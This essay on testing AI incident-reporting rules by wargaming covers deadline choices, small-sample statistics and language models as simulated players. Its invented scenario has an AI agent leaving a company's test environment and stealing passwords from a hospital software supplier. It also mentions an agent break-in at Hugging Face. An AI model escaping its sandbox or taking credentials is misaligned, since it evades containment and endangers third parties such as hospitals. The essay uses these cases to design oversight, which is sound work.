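They also need an incident that the rule covers. Most of SB 53's definition requires a death, an injury, or harm on the scale of a catastrophe, so it usually wouldn't cover an AI agent stealing passwords. The invented draft covers serious cybersecurity breaches, as the EU code does. Even a broad definition can leave doubt about what companies must report. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that companies had to report OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face under the AI Act but may not have to report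 future incidents.

In the scenario, an AI agent leaves a company's test environment and copies passwords from a firm that supplies software to hospitals. The company's engineers notice strange traffic on day 0 and confirm on day 1 that their agent caused it. Meanwhile, unknown to the players, criminals have found the copied passwords and will use them against the hospitals at noon on day 6.

Each role gets its own briefing:

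| Role | What the player knows at the start |
|---|---|
| Company's head of security | The test system has been contacting outside computers |
| Company's lawyer | An early admission could be used in court |
| Duty officer at the AI safety office | Nothing until somebody reports |
| Software supplier's technical chief | Somebody has logged in from an unfamiliar address |
| Hospital network's technical chief | The hospitals depend on the supplier's software |

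The official who drafted the rule watches but does not explain it. Someone from outside the office adjudicates. Before play begins, an engineer checks the times the adjudicator will use for tracing the agent. The four turns cover day 0, days 1 to 3, days 4 to 6, and days 7 to 16.

A group succeeds if, before noon on day 6, the office sends the hospitals a warning that identifies the supplier's software. Two people score this from the messages the players sent, after a colleague has removed every reference to the deadline. They also record how many hours the company's security staff spent on the report. A measure such as "quality of coordination" would let the scorers see what they expected.

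Finally, the director signs a statement of which results would change the rule. The office currently prefers a 15-day reporting deadline. It will switch to 72 hours if at least three of four groups succeed with the 72-hour deadline and at most one of four succeeds with the 15-day deadline, provided that reporting never takes the security staff more than half a working day. Even if the deadline makes no difference, luck could produce that pattern up to about 10 per cent of the time. The director accepts this risk because the office can amend the rule again next year.

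### Some faults need only one run

The office holds a trial run before the comparison. The company reports on day 3, and the duty officer drafts a warning to the hospitals. The office's lawyer then points out that the regulation lets the office pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the hospitals are private. The duty officer spends two days looking for an agency that can warn them. The passwords work on day 6.

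The invented regulation takes that list from SB 53, which allows the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general to send incident reports to the same recipients. The list does not include private organisations at risk. The Office of Emergency Services might decide that a warning in its own words is not a report and can therefore go to anybody, but it would be better to settle this before an incident.

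One run is enough to justify amending the clause. The draft assumed that the office could pass on a warning, and the run turned up a case where nobody was sure that it could. A lawyer can confirm the problem by reading the regulation. Running the exercise 50 more times might show how often duty officers find a way round the clause, but the office would want to fix it anyway.

A single run can also reveal a contradiction in a rule. Under SB 53, a company that discovers an imminent danger to life must tell an authority with jurisdiction within 24 hours, and the police could qualify. The company must also report to the Office of Emergency Services, but it has 15 days to do that. The office that specialises in AI incidents could therefore hear about the most dangerous ones after the police do. If a player in one run phones the police and assumes that no other report is needed, the drafters have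 found wording to clarify.

A fault that appears in play needs checking, because the player may have misread the rule or lacked a fact that an official would have. One run also can't show that a rule has no faults. If a fault would appear in a fifth of runs, the chance that it won't appear in any of four runs is 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

RAND's four runs of Robot Insurgency are most useful for showing which plans and powers players needed but could not find, such as a way to shut down selected systems. Smith and colleagues are waiting until they have enough runs of a single scenario before they look for trends or judge which policies are best.

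### Eight groups and two deadlines

The choice between a 15-day and a 72-hour deadline is different because no clause is clearly defective, so the office needs to know how often each deadline leads to a timely warning. It amends the regulation so that it can warn anyone at risk, recruits eight new groups, and assigns each a deadline by lot.

All four groups with the 72-hour deadline warn the hospitals in time. Of the four groups with the 15-day deadline, one does so because its lawyer decides to phone the office early. In the other three, the lawyer waits for a complete account, and the company reports between day 12 and day 16.

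"Four out of four" sounds conclusive, but it is compatible with a rule that fails half the time. Suppose that groups like these succeed with some fixed frequency. The chance that four in a row succeed is that frequency multiplied by itself four times. At a frequency of 47 per cent, the chance is 5 per cent, since 0.47 × 0.47 × 0.47 × 0.47 is about 0.05. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the office can therefore rule out frequencies below about 47 per cent and nothing higher. Unanimous results become more informative only slowly:

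| Groups, all successful | Lowest frequency not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 8 | 69% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 29 | 90% |

Fisher's exact test can assess the difference between the deadlines by calculating how often luck alone would divide the successes so unevenly. Five of the eight groups succeeded. If the deadline made no difference, every set of five groups was equally likely to be the set that succeeded, and there are 56 such sets. Four of them include every group with the 72-hour deadline, so luck alone would produce a result this favourable to 72 hours about 7 per cent of the time.

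Researchers often require less than 5 per cent, so a journal might call the result inconclusive. The director need not treat it that way, because staff set the trigger in advance, the result met it, and a mistaken 72-hour rule would mostly mean some extra paperwork for companies. If the rule ordered companies to switch off models that hospitals depend on, the director should demand much stronger evidence.

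The figure depends heavily on one player's decision to telephone early, so the report should describe that decision. Without that call, the result would have been four successes against none, which luck would produce about 1.4 per cent of the time. If a second lawyer had telephoned early, it would have been four against two, which luck would produce about 21 per cent of the time.

### What the groups share

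Both calculations assume that the groups are independent, like separate coin tosses, but all eight faced the same stolen passwords on the same day. If the criminals had struck on day 2, a 72-hour deadline might have made no difference. If they had struck on day 20, most groups with the 15-day deadline would probably have succeeded. The 47 per cent applies to this scenario, played by similar people with the same staff, and is very little evidence of how often the rule would work in real incidents.

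The facilitator may also influence every group in the same direction. If the facilitator looks impatient whenever the lawyer hesitates, all the lawyers may report earlier than they would at work. Survey statisticians correct for this similarity. If the correlation between any two groups' results is 0.5, four groups provide about as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and the lower limit for four successes falls from 47 per cent to roughly 15.

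If one facilitator runs all the 72-hour groups and another runs all the 15-day groups, nobody can separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the facilitator. Organisers can avoid this by having each facilitator run two groups under each deadline. They should also keep the scenario fixed during a comparison. RAND changed Robot Insurgency slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion. That is sensible when the aim is to discover problems, but it would make a comparison of two deadlines unreliable if the groups under one deadline mostly played the later version.

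Analysts can weaken the evidence further by examining many outcomes after play ends. If each of ten unrelated outcomes has a 7 per cent chance of favouring 72 hours this strongly through luck, the chance that at least one does is about 52 per cent. The office therefore chose the warning to the hospitals as its main measure before anyone played.

### The redraft and the replay

Before changing the deadline, the office's analysts look for the assumption that did most to produce the result. They settle on the engineers' speed. In all eight runs, the company confirmed on day 1 that its agent was responsible. It could easily have taken a week, and the deadline in both drafts runs from discovery, which a cautious lawyer could take to mean confirmation. If the engineers suspect their agent on day 0 and confirm it on day 7, the last day for reporting is:

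| Deadline | Clock starts at suspicion | Clock starts at confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | Day 3 | Day 10 |
| 15 days | Day 15 | Day 22 |

Only one of the four combinations guarantees a report before the attack on day 6. When the clock starts could matter almost as much as the length of the deadline, which the office had been arguing about.

The redraft therefore requires a report within 72 hours after a company has good reason to believe that an incident has happened, as New York's law does. That creates a new problem, because a company that reports on a suspicion will not know much. The office can borrow a solution from the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*. Under the code, a company's first report covers the harm, the model involved, the chain of events and the response so far, and notes what the company does not yet know. The company must then update an unresolved case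 at least every four weeks and send a final report, with a root-cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving it.

California and New York allow companies to amend their first report but do not require them to. The first report they require is also much shorter, with a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. Writing that should not take 15 days, so if companies need the time, it is probably to decide whether they have to report at all.

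The office replays the exercise with new players, since the first groups know what happens on day 6. In this version, the company needs a week to confirm the cause. Players fill in a real form so the office can time them. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes one such form, which the Commission issued in November 2025 to match the EU code. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York has already launched a portal for its law, so officials there could test their own procedure before or soon after the law takes effect.

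Suppose three of four groups warn the hospitals in time, but in the fourth, the lawyer and the head of security argue until day 7 about whether strange traffic is sufficient evidence. The office adds two examples of sufficient evidence to the rule. It doesn't need to know whether such arguments would happen in a tenth of companies or half, because adding the examples has no downside.

It also has to test the redraft against a false alarm. In another version of the scenario, a student caused the strange traffic and the company's agent did nothing wrong. The company reports its suspicion on day 3, and the office warns the hospitals, which disconnect the software for a day and cancel operations. A 72-hour deadline looks less attractive in this version. The office might respond by requiring each warning to state how confident the company is and letting the hospitals decide whether to disconnect.

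False alarms would matter more if the office received 40 reported suspicions a month. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect the choice of how to sort such reports, among others, to shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also want California to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents, which conflicts with sorting reports well when there are few staff. The organisers can test this by placing the important report among 39 others and recording when the duty officer reaches it.

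When the director publishes the final rule, an explanatory note can list each change and the run that prompted it, so outsiders can see how the exercise changed the rule.

### Many runs with different assumptions

The replay changed how long the engineers took and whether the alarm was real. A larger programme can vary its assumptions more systematically. The best-known public example simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham published it in *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023) for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Washington think tank that later hosted the congressional simulation.

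They ran the game 24 times. They began with a base case that used what they considered the most likely value of each important assumption, then changed assumptions to see which ones altered the outcome. In most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. China won when Taiwan fought alone. American access to bases in Japan also proved essential to the defense.

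The 24 runs are much better evidence about what the outcome of an invasion depends on than about how likely a real invasion is to fail. The organisers chose how many runs would use pessimistic assumptions, so they could have changed the share of failed invasions without learning anything new about the war. A planner who reads that the defence requires Japanese bases knows which agreement to protect, even without knowing how likely the war is.

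The AI safety office could do the same with eight runs. Two deadlines, two speeds of investigation (a day or a week) and two kinds of incident (real or a false alarm) make eight combinations. Playing each once still gives four runs under each deadline, as in the first comparison, but they now cover four situations instead of one. If the 72-hour deadline leads to earlier warnings in all four, the office can be more confident that the advantage does not depend on a single scenario.

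However, each combination gets only one run. If the 72-hour deadline fails when the investigation is slow and the alarm is real, the office cannot tell whether that combination or a stubborn lawyer in the group caused the failure. A reasonable compromise is to play all eight combinations and then repeat those with surprising results.

In experimental wargaming, researchers hold the scenario fixed, change one feature, assign players to the versions at random and run the game many times. The nuclear game SIGNAL varied weapons in this way. Suppose the office compared two deadlines whose true success rates were 25 and 75 per cent. It would need about 15 groups for each deadline to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference by Fisher's test at the 5 per cent level. With five players in each group, it would need 150 people to test one question about one scenario.

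Experiments of that size usually have to use simpler games and less senior players. They work well for questions that students can help answer, such as whether people understand "reasonable belief", but less well for finding out whether a company's general counsel would risk a lawsuit.

### Language models as players

Using AI systems as players could make hundreds of runs affordable. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* says a typical American government game costs between hundreds of thousands and millions of dollars. It also notes that the best players are busy and Chinese or Russian officials are hardly available. Language models could stand in for them. They could also help organisers write many different opening scenarios, whereas CSIS thinks human designers tend to pick the worst case and push every game towards war.

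Hogan and Brennen (2024) released free software called Snow Globe, an early attempt to run wargames with language models, which they describe in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*. One model acts as the moderator. Others play people, working from a short description of each person's outlook, and state in ordinary prose what they would do. The moderator, which is told to include unexpected consequences, then combines the players' plans into a story. The most common faults were repetition from one turn to the next and stories that departed from what the players had decided.

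Hogan and Brennen tried Snow Globe on HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about AI incidents in which players draw a random incident and a series of injects (new developments). Snow Globe finished a game in less than a minute, while a small group of people may need 20 minutes or more. But a single model answered for the whole group, so players could not withhold information from one another. The software can also give each player a separate and incomplete record of events, which the deadline exercise would need.

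They also simulated a crisis between two fictional countries that both wanted the same province. Each leader was either a dove, told to avoid war at all costs, or a hawk, told to put the national goal first even if it meant starting a war. They ran each pairing 20 times:

| Leaders | Runs with armed conflict |
|---|---|
| Two doves | 1 of 20 |
| A dove and a hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Two hawks | 14 of 20 |

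By the same test, luck would produce a gap as large as the one between four and 14 only about 0.2 per cent of the time. With only 20 runs, the gap between one and four is much less certain, since luck would produce one that large about 17 per cent of the time.

A low probability that the result was due to chance also means less here than it would with human players. All 60 runs used the same kind of software with the same instructions, so the test separates the effect of the instructions from the model's random variation. It does not show that real leaders would behave this way. The hawks had practically been given permission to start a war, and Hogan and Brennen advise against trusting the raw probabilities. They valued the result mainly because an earlier study had found that models were too little affected by the backgrounds of the players they were imitating.

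That earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024), compared human players with language models. In its final version, 214 national security experts played a crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated teams in the same game. The human and simulated responses agreed considerably at a high level but differed significantly in individual actions and strategic tendencies. Those differences matter for a test of a reporting rule, which measures individual actions. A simulated lawyer who agrees that transparency is important but reports on day 1 instead of day 12 would make the 15-day deadline look harmless.

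These results are now mainly of historical interest. The small open model that worked best in Snow Globe had seven billion parameters and could run on a gaming laptop. The models of late 2026 are far more capable. They may imitate a cautious lawyer very well or fail in ways the 2024 models did not, so a regulator should test the model it intends to use.

The invented office could run such a test by giving a model the briefings from the eight human runs, without the results, and simulating each deadline 200 times. If nearly all the simulated companies reported early under the 15-day deadline, when only one of the four human groups did, the office would have good reason to think that the simulated lawyers were too cooperative. It might then adjust their instructions. But the adjusted model would have to predict the replay without being given the results, because the office could adjust almost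 any model until it matched eight old games.

Even if a model passed, 1,000 runs with it would not be equivalent to runs with 1,000 groups of people. The model's runs have far more in common than a facilitator, because the same training shaped every player and usually the adjudicator too. Using models from several companies would help a little, although they have learned from much of the same text. The office should also hesitate to test a rule for AI companies using a model built by one of them, or should at least compare its answers with those of another company's model.

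Simulated players are therefore best used to look for faults that a person can check. The office could run the first draft 500 times overnight and, after each run, ask the players which clause had stopped them from doing something useful. Many of the complaints would be mistaken. But if some concerned the duty officer's power to warn a private hospital, a lawyer could check those against the regulation the next morning.
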